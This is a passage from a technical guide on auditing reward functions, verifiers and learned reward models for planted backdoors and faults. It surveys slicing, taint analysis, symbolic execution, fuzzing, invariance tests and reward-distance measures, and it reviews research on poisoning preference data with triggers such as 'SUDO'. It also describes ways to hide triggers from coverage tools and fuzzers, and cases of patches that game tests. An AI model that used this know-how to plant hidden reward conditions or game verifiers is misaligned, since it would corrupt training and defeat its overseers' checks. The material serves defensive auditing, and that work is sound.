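Finally, the text on the screen can differ from the text that Python reads. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes Trojan Source, a technique published by Boucher and Anderson. It uses invisible characters that control text direction to display code in a different order from the one the compiler processes. Most compilers accept these characters in comments and strings. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists other deceptive characters, including invisible ones, backspaces and letters that look alike. For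 example, a variable called `pending` with a Cyrillic "е" is a different variable from the one with a Latin "e". A search for non-ASCII characters finds nearly all of these, but it must also cover control characters to find backspaces, which are part of ASCII. If a file has legitimate comments in another script, the reviewer can compare its characters with the Unicode Consortium's table of look-alikes.

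### Program slicing

Program slicing is the method used by hand on the listing above. A slicing tool first builds a graph with one node for each statement. It draws an arrow from statement $m$ to statement $n$ if $n$ uses a value that $m$ sets, or if $m$ decides whether $n$ runs. The backward slice from $n$ is then

$$\text{Slice}(n) = \{\, m : m \to^{*} n \,\},$$

where $\to^{*}$ means a path of zero or more arrows. In a file of a thousand lines, this can reduce the reading to the few dozen that could affect the reward. The slice contains honest dependencies as well as hidden ones, so someone still has to compare it with the list of allowed inputs.

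Siddiq and colleagues used a coarser version to study code that comes with downloaded models. They started from the files that Python runs when someone loads a model and kept only the code reachable from those files through function calls and imports. This reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis works forwards. The auditor marks certain inputs as sources, and the tool copies the mark to every value computed from them. For an assignment $x = f(a, b)$, the marks combine as

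$$T(x) = T(a) \cup T(b).$$

A taint-analysis tool marks data from chosen sources and raises an alarm if a mark reaches a chosen destination, the sink. In a reward audit, the sources are the inputs that are not on the allowed list, and the sink is the returned number. Analysis tools such as CodeQL mostly come with rules for other dangers, such as text from a web form reaching a system command, so the auditor has to write new ones. Custom rules can work well. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gobbi and Kinder used CodeQL in 2023 to find 125 malicious JavaScript packages with no false positives.

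Simple taint analysis misses the condition in the listing. If the auditor marks the comments, the mark reaches `notes` but not `pending`, because line 19 assigns the constant 0. The comment affects `pending` only by determining whether line 19 runs, which is called an implicit flow. A tool can follow implicit flows by marking everything that a marked condition controls, but it then marks many harmless values too. Conditions that hold only inside one error-handling branch are another routine source of false alarms, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026).

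### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution replaces the inputs with unknowns and records the conditions under which each path through the program runs. A solver then looks for inputs that satisfy those conditions. For the listing, the auditor asks whether an answer can fail a test and still get a reward of 1. Let $F$ be the number of failures among $n$ tests and $P$ the final value of `pending`. The solver needs

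$$F > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min(F, P) = 0, \qquad P = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the comment is present,} \\ n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since $F$ is positive, $P$ must be 0. But $n$ is at least $F$, so $P$ can be 0 only if the comment is present. The solver therefore returns an answer that contains `# checked`, which gives the auditor the trigger and proof that it works.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) tested a closely related method on programs that control industrial plants. The programs contained logic bombs, hidden code that stays dormant until a trigger occurs and then sabotages the process. In one published collection, the method found 149 of 150 bombs, recovered their triggers and raised no false alarms. In a later version of the collection, which added bombs built on nonlinear arithmetic,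 it found only 49% because the solver ran out of time.

Earlier tools for the same programming language omitted the contents of certain blocks when translating a program for analysis. The bombs were inside those blocks, so clean and sabotaged programs had identical translations. A Python analysis that skips a compiled library would likewise miss any condition hidden there. The method of Dantas and colleagues detects only behaviour that violates a stated rule, so an auditor would have to supply one, such as "no answer that fails a test gets a reward of 1".

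Symbolic execution is also limited by the number of paths, which can double with every branch. Thirty independent branches produce more than a billion paths, so the method is more practical for a short reward function than for the training framework around it.

### Where Python defeats these tools

All three methods depend on identifying which code each call will run, but in Python this may not be determined until the program runs. A program can compute the name of a function to call or a module to import, replace a function in memory, or use `eval` to run text as code. *CHASE* (2026), a work on malicious Python packages, lists such dynamically constructed code among the things that static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot handle. A slicing tool can assume that an unclear call might affect anything, which expands the slice to most of the program, or it can ignore the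 call and possibly miss the hidden dependency.

A function that runs tests and returns 1 or 0 rarely needs any of these features. The auditor can reasonably ask the team to rewrite it without them and to explain why if they refuse.

### How often reviewers find planted code

The available measurements mostly concern malicious packages and ordinary security flaws, not reward functions. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), Ryan, Khalil and colleagues tested 13 language models, and their results suggest that hidden reward conditions would be harder to find than most malware. The models first had to judge whether a file was malicious. They rarely missed a malicious file, but in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, at least half of the alarms were false. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes, although the test had only 10 malicious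 and 93 harmless files.

The models then had to name the suspicious features of 370 malicious packages. They missed 29% of commands sent to the operating system, 77% of conditional triggers, 81% of cases of error suppression and 97% of dynamic imports. A typical malicious package also steals passwords or contacts a strange server, so a model can flag it without noticing the trigger, but a backdoored reward function may contain nothing suspicious except the trigger. Most of the tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may miss fewer features.

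False alarms matter more when planted code is rare. Ryan and colleagues estimate that the Python package index has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of current detectors at 15 to 30%. If a detector finds 90% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 73 \times 0.15} \approx 7.6\%.$$

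Live trials fit this estimate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that between 4.4% and 18.7% of alarms were correct when detectors checked new uploads. Hidden conditions in reward code are probably rarer still, so an alarm justifies little more than reading the code.

A reviewer can also reject bad code for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on proposed code changes with known security flaws. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 harmful changes but identified the flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence was outside the edited files. The researchers' own tool, PRGuard, blocked 22 changes and identified 22 flaws using the DeepSeek v4-pro model. The comparison may favour PRGuard, since it had already discovered 12 of the 31 flaws with another model. Across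 50 harmless changes, PRGuard wrongly blocked four with DeepSeek and five with GPT-5.5. CodeQL's standard security rules, which applied to 21 of the 31 cases, identified no flaws.

These flaws were security holes such as missing permission checks, so the percentages may not apply to triggers. Auditors should still distinguish a judgment that code is flawed from an explanation of the flaw. If a reviewer, human or automated, calls reward.py suspicious, the auditor should ask which input is suspect and which lines let it affect the reward.

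Even a tool built to find planted backdoors can miss a condition like the toy one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, which runs old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of system calls, the requests by which a program opens files, uses the network or starts other programs. Lily detected 90% of backdoors in single code changes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 83% in full releases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Kokkonis and colleagues reason that any meaningful backdoor must use system calls. That is true of backdoors that give an intruder access, but changing a reward from 0 to 1 requires no system call.

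There is less evidence on people. *research sabotage in ml codebases* describes a benchmark of nine machine learning research projects with sabotaged variants. These projects are closer to reward code than malicious packages are. Language models, and people assisted by them, searched for the sabotage. Some of the people were badly overconfident, and Gemini 3.1 flagged almost everything as suspicious, often stating confidence above 90%, even though it had been told to be more cautious.

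Human reviewers may also never open the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of published papers. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had read the analysis code, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened it. A language model can therefore be useful for a first pass over all the files from the trace. A person can then check the route from each reported input to the reward.

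### Hidden logic in downloaded model code

Many models come with Python files that define their structure, and loading the model runs those files. The user usually has to allow this with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms. Scanning these files produces many unhelpful alerts. On Hugging Face, the largest platform, 78% of the alerts from the scanner Bandit concerned `assert` statements, a common way of checking assumptions in code.

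*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's code can secretly change what the model learns. In its scenario, a company downloads a model and trains it further on private data. Hidden logic in the model's code recognises secrets in the data, such as access keys, and makes the model memorise them so that an attacker can later retrieve them by querying the trained model. In the main experiments, which used artificial secrets, the attack recovered more than 98% of them exactly. The model's performance on its ordinary task fell by at most 3%, and the reported training loss stayed close to that of a normal run.

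Four scanning tools, including Bandit and Semgrep, raised no alerts on the malicious files. Li and colleagues also ran 20 audits with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which identified the attack. The models typically described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. The attack was a laboratory demonstration that targeted private data rather than a reward, but it shows that a file outside the training scripts can alter training without the usual checks detecting it.

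A team takes the same risk if it downloads a reward model or a judge and runs the code that comes with it. The auditor should therefore read that code too, or ask the team to use a model that loads without custom code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tracing data through the model code by hand might reveal the hidden logic, but they did not test this.

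## Testing reward and metric code by running it

People reading the code can overlook a hidden condition, so auditors also run the code on inputs whose correct score they can establish independently. Differential testing compares the code with a second implementation. Fuzzing runs the code on many generated inputs. Invariance testing changes something that should not affect the score and checks that the score stays the same. These tests can reveal a hidden condition only if at least one input satisfies it, so the choice of inputs matters as much as their number.

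### Comparing the code with a reference implementation

Differential testing needs a reference implementation, a second version of the reward that someone writes from the specification without looking at the original. About ten lines are enough for reward.py, the verifier listed earlier. The reference implementation must not import runtests, or the two versions would share its faults.

The best inputs are the answers saved during training. One pass over 8,000 problems, with eight answers to each, produces 64,000 answers. The auditor scores them with the reference and compares the results with the rewards in the training log. Using the logged rewards instead of running reward.py again also catches a condition on a date, a machine or a training step that no longer holds. If the log and a correct reference agree on every answer, no hidden condition in the verifier changed a reward in that pass,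 however rare its trigger. In the toy example, a failing answer that contained `# checked` would have a logged reward of 1 and a reference reward of 0.

When two programs disagree, someone still has to read the specification to learn which one is wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran this kind of comparison on software repair tasks, with a known correct fix, the gold patch, as the reference. Of 873 patches that had passed their tests and so entered a coding agent's training data, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the gold patch on a case that the task's description covers. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. One of the wrong fixes recognised the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a table. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the description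 more closely than the gold patch did.

Comparing patches with the reference also prevents false alarms. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened part of SWE-bench. When the prompt included none of the gold patch, 28 of the 91 patches that passed (31%) were correct fixes. With an excerpt in the prompt and the comparison applied, on 57.8% of tasks the model found a passing patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so on 22.4%, so how sound a verifier looks depends partly on the model used to attack it.

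### Fuzzing deliberately faulty verifiers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, combined fuzzing with differential testing. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each of three small verifiers, which checked arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions. A program generated answers from templates and labeled each one right or wrong, and both versions scored the same answers. Ray repeated this with ten random seeds. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a version accepted.

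| Verifier | Wrong answers per seed | Faulty version | Strict version | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 120 | 0.832 | 0 | Accepts the first number anywhere in the text |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0.869 | 0 | Checks that fields exist but not their values |
| Python functions | 100 | 0.557 | 0 | Accepts a printed result instead of a returned one |

Ray then added checks to the faulty versions one at a time. For math, requiring a marker before the final answer cut the number of accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. A check for contradictory final answers removed none, although it might have removed some if Ray had added it first. For JSON, checking argument values made the largest improvement, cutting accepted wrong answers from 374 to 187. For Python, requiring a returned result cut them from 55 to 26, and hidden tests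 removed the remaining 26.

Ray also ran 100 of the math answers through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number but lacked the marker that Ray's rules require, so the disagreement is more about format than arithmetic. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not parse any of them. Counting those 80 failures as correct rejections would wrongly give the tool a perfect score.

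Unlike Arunkumar and colleagues, Ray did not train a language model against the verifiers. Ray instead used a simple search that kept whichever math templates earned a reward. With the faulty verifier, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict version accepted only 15.4% of its answers. The study is a good argument for fuzzing a verifier before training, since the tests run on an ordinary computer.

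Ray's result is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the faults tested are broad imitations of accidental bugs. If a verifier accepts 83% of wrong answers, two random wrong answers expose it 97% of the time. A planted condition can be far narrower, such as accepting any answer that contains the line `# checked`. Ray's templates for Python answers include infinite loops, wrong function names and hard-coded results, but nothing that would produce that line. A strict verifier with that condition added would very probably have kept its false-positive rate of zero. Ray says that the zero applies only to the generated cases.

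Generated answers can also differ from those a model writes, and a model's answers change as it learns. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without a reference answer and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

### Changes that should not move the score

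Invariance tests, which software engineers call metamorphic tests, need no reference implementation. The auditor changes something that is not on the list of allowed inputs, then checks whether the score stays the same.

For reward.py, the auditor can delete all comments from the saved answers and score them again. The toy verifier gives a failing answer with `# checked` a reward of 1 before the deletion and 0 after it. Deleting comments works much better here than adding random ones, which will practically never match the trigger. If the model ever earned a reward by using the trigger, the saved answers must contain it.

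For metric.py, the auditor can take one checkpoint's saved answers and score them under the names of all ten checkpoints. The ten scores must be equal. Doing this for every checkpoint takes 100 evaluations, or 50,000 scored answers, and exposes any condition that depends only on the name. Scoring the problems in a different order, then scoring each in a fresh process, exposes caches and counters that carry over between problems. The auditor should also run the scoring with the clock set to the date of the original evaluation and to several other dates.

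Combinations of features are harder to cover. Testing for a condition that needs both a particular name and a particular day of the year takes up to 3,650 evaluations, or about 1.8 million scored answers, and each further feature multiplies that number. So it makes sense to start with the combinations that occurred in the original evaluation.

Programs that finish close to the time limit can score differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should first score everything twice without changing anything. Rajan likewise ran each reference twice and dropped the inputs on which its outputs differed. In an audit, it is safer to inspect such items than to drop them, since a hidden condition that applies at random could also make the results differ.

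Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four math verifiers this way. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of them, and in the default configuration white space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Ordinary bugs will therefore cause most failed invariance tests.

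The opposite test is to make a change that must lower the score. Xin added 1 to correct whole-number answers, and three of the verifiers rejected every altered answer. The fourth accepted 206 of the 1,287 it judged, or 16%. It accepted none of the altered answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, and 10,001 is within 0.01% of 10,000. Nobody planted this rule, but it behaves like a backdoor trigger. An auditor can find such boundaries by breaking down error rates by every feature available to the code, such as the answer's size, length or source.

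*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes similar tests on a verifier for scientific computing tasks, where tolerances also caused errors. The verifier rejected all 9,901 outputs that ignored one of the inputs. In a separate audit it gave the wrong verdict in 9 of 1,200 cases, and two of the outputs it wrongly accepted were off by a single unit, within its declared tolerance.

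### How many random tests find a trigger

Suppose a fraction $p$ of generated inputs satisfies a hidden condition. The chance that $n$ independent inputs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To find it with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Finding a condition that holds for one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, and finding one that holds for one in a million takes about 3 million. If each test runs a program for a second, 3 million tests take 35 days on one processor or about eight hours on a hundred. The auditor can shorten this by replacing `count_failures` with a stand-in that always reports one failure. The rest of `reward.py` runs in microseconds, and any reward of 1 is then an error. These tests don't cover the `runtests` library, so it needs its own.

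The fraction $p$ depends on how the auditor generates the inputs. A random line of nine printable characters matches `# checked` about once in $6 \times 10^{17}$ tests. At a million tests a second, finding it with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 years. A language model writes plausible comments, and if it produces this comment once in every 100,000 answers, 300,000 answers are enough for the same confidence. Sampling from the model that the team trained is therefore far better than generating random text.

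The formula also gives an upper limit on $p$. If $n$ tests find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/n$, or about one in 21,000 for 64,000 answers. If the trigger depends only on the problem, the eight answers to each problem count as one independent test, and the limit rises to about one in 2,700. Both limits apply only to new inputs from the same source, so someone who knows the trigger could still supply it on purpose.

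A more refined estimate has the same weakness. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares testing to a survey of insects in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. If a million tests produce four kinds of behaviour that each occurred once, the chance that the next test shows something new is about four in a million. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when no test has exposed an error, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one. The estimates were reasonably accurate when Böhme checked them on six open-source programs.

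In a million random tests of the toy verifier, every ordinary path would occur thousands of times, so the estimate would be zero. That is nearly right for the next random input, but it doesn't help an auditor who is worried about an input that an attacker has chosen.

### Searching for the trigger

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on random testing by using the results of earlier tests. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, makes small changes to them and repeats. Modern versions also split the comparison of a long string into comparisons of single characters, so the fuzzer keeps an input that gets one more character right. Finding `# checked` one character at a time takes at most $9 \times 95 = 855$ attempts. Some fuzzers also copy the value that the program is comparing against directly into the input.

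Even more simply, an auditor with the source code can collect all the string constants in reward.py and insert each one into a failing answer as a separate line. The trigger is one of only a handful in the file.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, measured how well guided fuzzing finds planted code. ROSA, an earlier tool from the group that built Lily, flags an input when the program makes different system calls from those it made on a similar input. They ran it for up to eight hours at a time on programs with 17 backdoors, seven of them from real incidents. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs, after an hour and a half on average. All 24 failures happened because the fuzzer never produced the trigger. The search works the same way in a reward audit, but the auditor would have to use a reference implementation instead of system calls to recognise the trigger.

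ROSA missed a backdoor in a Belkin router in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten when the inputs concentrated on web addresses, where the trigger was. For a verifier, suitable starting inputs would include saved answers with unusual comments, formats or lengths.

Other methods steer the search towards code that few inputs reach. *FairFuzz* (2017) changes inputs in ways that keep them on rarely used branches, and it quickly covered more code than competing fuzzers on nearly all of its test programs. *Rare-Seed Generation for Fuzzing* (Saha, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) first calculates which paths random inputs are unlikely to take, then uses concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input, records the conditions it met and solves for an input that would take a different path. Three fuzzers covered more code when they started from these inputs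 than from a random one. Concolic execution uses the same kind of constraint solving as symbolic execution, but it follows one path at a time.

These methods fail when a condition gives no sign that a guess is getting closer. If the verifier compares a hash of the comment with a stored hash, a nearly correct comment produces a completely different hash, so the fuzzer cannot improve its guess. A solver cannot practically work backwards from the hash either. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the backdoor in the compression tool xz for a similar reason, since its trigger requires a valid digital signature. Such a condition is easier to find by reading the code, because a 60-line verifier rarely needs to hash an answer.

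Coverage can also mislead. After a test run, a coverage report lists the lines that never ran, and in the toy verifier line 19 would stand out at once. But an attacker could write the condition as arithmetic:

```python
pending = len(tests) * ("# checked" not in notes)
```

This line runs for every answer, so the coverage report shows full coverage whether or not any answer contained the trigger. The line also gives no guidance to a fuzzer that tracks only branches, although the trigger still appears in the list of string constants. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that the code has no backdoor, but a line that never ran always deserves a closer look.

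### Rewards that differ for good reasons

A verifier returns 1 or 0, so any disagreement with the reference is easy to see. The reward for a maze or a robot can take many values, and two correct implementations may return different numbers at every step. They may use different units. One of them may also include potential shaping, an extra reward of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

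where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step and the potential $\Phi$ is a number assigned to each state. Adding this term never changes which policies are best.

The maze with the pacing agent shows why. Suppose its designer sets $\Phi$ to $-0.1$ times the distance to the exit, instead of rewarding only the steps towards it. A step closer now adds about 0.1 to the reward, and a step back subtracts about 0.1. Over a whole episode, all the shaping terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. An agent that starts ten steps from the exit collects exactly 1 in extra reward whether it walks straight out or paces forever, so it gains nothing by pacing.

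Subtracting a shaped reward from an unshaped one would show a difference at almost every step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and units. It first converts each reward $R$ to a canonical form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

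where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The other two terms do the same for the state $s'$ and for any constant shift.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. The result is the Pearson distance

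$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two canonical rewards rise and fall together exactly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the distance.

### Why a small distance can hide a trigger

Suppose the reference reward has a variance of 1 in canonical form, and a hidden condition adds 1 on a random 0.1% of transitions, independently of the reference. The added part has a variance of about 0.001, so

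$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.001}} \approx 0.9995, \qquad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.0005}{2}} \approx 0.016.$$

If none of the sampled transitions contains the trigger, the estimated distance is exactly 0. With 1,000 transitions this happens 37% of the time, and with 3,000 it happens 5% of the time, in line with the $3/p$ rule.

Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a task where a moving point has to steer around a wall to a goal. A network had learned one of these rewards from labelled examples. With transitions sampled from random actions, its distance from the true reward was 0.036. Agents trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, with an average return of −5.5 compared with −5.2. By comparison, a distance of 0.016 looks harmless.

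Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, but agents trained on it had a return of −30.4. Any distance limit loose enough to accept the good learned reward would also have accepted Mirage. When they sampled from a mixture of random and expert actions, which reached the false goal more often, the distance rose to 0.397. An auditor who does not know where the trigger is cannot be sure of choosing a mixture that reaches it.

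This seems to contradict the main theorem about EPIC, which limits the harm that a small distance allows. Let $\pi_A$ be the best policy for the reference reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ the best policy for the audited reward $R_B$. The regret is the return, measured by $R_A$, that is lost by following $\pi_B$ instead of $\pi_A$. The theorem states that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D.$$

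The number $K$ contains the answer. It must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as likely under either of the two policies, at any time step, as in the distribution behind the sample. If the triggered transitions make up 0.1% of that distribution but policy $\pi_B$ learns to make one at some step with certainty, $K$ is at least 1,000. Take a reference reward that is equally often 1 and −1, so that its norm is 1, and a discount rate of 0.99. The bound is then at least

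$$16 \times 1000 \times 100 \times 0.016 \approx 25{,}000.$$

Every return in this example lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the theorem, though correct, guarantees nothing useful. If the distribution gives the triggered transitions no weight, no value of $K$ is large enough and the theorem does not apply. An estimated distance of 0 then gives no information about what happens when the trigger is present.

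Auditors can get more from EPIC by looking at individual transitions. After putting both rewards into canonical form and on the same scale, they can sort the transitions by how much the rewards differ, largest first. In the worked example, about one difference in 1,000 is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. The large differences barely change the average, but they appear at the top of the sorted list.

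### What STARC changes

STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, uses the rules of the environment as well as the rewards. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function pays 1 in either case, and another pays 2 for the first state and 0 for the second. The action earns 1 on average under both, so they teach the same behaviour. STARC treats them as equal, while EPIC may not. One version of its canonical form is

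$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ now follows the environment's own probabilities and $V(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy expects from state $s$. STARC then scales each result to a standard size and measures how far apart the two are.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The worst possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither the upper nor the lower bound. EPIC does have a regret bound, but it depends on the raw size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

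In an environment small enough to list every transition, the STARC distance between the reference reward and a backdoored one is always above 0 if the backdoor changes the ranking of policies. In larger environments, the auditor has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, though the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for the reward's exact opposite. They suspect that random errors add up in this method instead of cancelling out. An auditor should therefore first measure the distance between the reference and a shaped copy of itself, to learn what estimate to expect when two rewards are equivalent.

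Samples can also be too sparse for EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares. An agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them, but EPIC's averages also need rewards for the others, which may be missing or undefined. The paper's distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form to handle uneven samples, and it avoids the compute-intensive calculation of $V$ that STARC requires. SRRD is therefore a sensible choice when only a log of transitions survives, though it cannot recover the reward for a triggered transition that nobody recorded.

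### The order of the tests

Cheap tests should come first, as should tests that use the records of the run under audit.

| Step | Test | If scores differ | If they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the saved answers twice | Time limits, randomness or stored values affect the score | Later differences need another explanation |
| 2 | Compare every logged reward or score with the reference | The code, the log or the reference is wrong | The verdicts in this record are right, if the reference is |
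| 3 | Delete comments, swap names, reorder items, change the date | A forbidden input affects the score | The tested changes have no effect on these answers |
| 4 | Score deliberately wrong answers | A test or tolerance is too loose | The code rejects these kinds of error |
| 5 | Sample new answers from the model | The differing answer may contain a trigger | The condition affects fewer than about $3/n$ of such answers |
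| 6 | Run a guided fuzzer, starting with the code's own constants | The input reproduces the fault | The search failed, which does not give a probability |
| 7 | Solve for inputs that reach any line that never ran | The solution is a candidate trigger | If the solver proves there is none, the line is unreachable in its model |

For rewards with many values, the comparison in step 2 uses canonical forms and the sorted list of differences. If the solver in step 7 times out, someone has to read the line and explain it.

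After any repair, the auditor should start again from step 1, because a repair can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known wrong patches, the gold patch failed 61.9% of those tests. A team that added them without checking would have penalized correct answers.

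## Checking reward models that were learned from data

The earlier tests suit hand-written reward code, but in a learned reward model a hidden condition is stored in the network's parameters. Someone may have put it there by altering the preference data, or the team may have downloaded a model that already contained it, often without any data to inspect. The BadJudge experiments showed that a language model used as a judge can have the same fault.

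### How flipped comparisons teach a trigger

Each training example consists of a question $x$, the answer $y^+$ that a rater preferred and the answer $y^-$ that the rater rejected. The reward model $r$ gives each answer a number, and training reduces the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability that a rater prefers $y^+$.

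Suppose raters choose the safer of two answers in 75% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is then $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.10 in favour of the safer answer. If an attacker flips a random 0.5% of the labels, the share falls only to 74.75% and the gap to 1.09. But if the attacker also adds the same rare word to the question in every flipped comparison, the safer answer wins only 25% of the comparisons with that word, and the best-fitting gap there is −1.10. No unflipped comparison contains the word, so the model can fit both groups at once.

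When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, it learns from the gap between their scores. If the backdoor's trigger is a word in the prompt, a fixed bonus for that word would raise both scores equally and cancel out of the gap, so the model has to learn that the word reverses the ranking of the two answers. An auditor should therefore test pairs of answers instead of single ones.

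### A backdoored reward model can leave the policy clean

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in a learned reward model. They added the word "SUDO" to some questions in a public set of safety comparisons and flipped the labels on those comparisons. Flipping 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the set, cut a seven-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on pairs containing "SUDO" from 73.3% to 42.5%. They then trained language models against the poisoned reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

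| Flipped share | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, trigger | Backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Completely reversing the clean model's rankings would give an accuracy of about 27%, so at 5% the reward model's rankings were almost fully reversed. Accuracy without the trigger never fell.

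Backdooring the policy required far more poisoned data than backdooring the reward model. Rando and Tramèr suggest that extra poison helps because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings and puts the trigger in more of the questions used in reinforcement learning. With 3% of the data poisoned, the backdoor did reach the policy when they trained for a second pass over the questions, or when they poisoned only questions about murder. A clean policy is therefore poor evidence that its reward model is clean, and a team that reuses the reward model for a longer run may end up with a backdoored policy.

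Other early attacks used more ordinary patterns. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, later retitled *RLHFPoison* (2023), used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger for longer answers. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than a clean one for 70.15% of such questions and 54.37% of others. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues used no trigger and instead added comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen company or group. Adding 4.6% to one dataset in this way raised the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred such answers to the original best answers from 22.2% to 87.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%. One round of training against the reward model doubled the frequency of such answers in most of their experiments.

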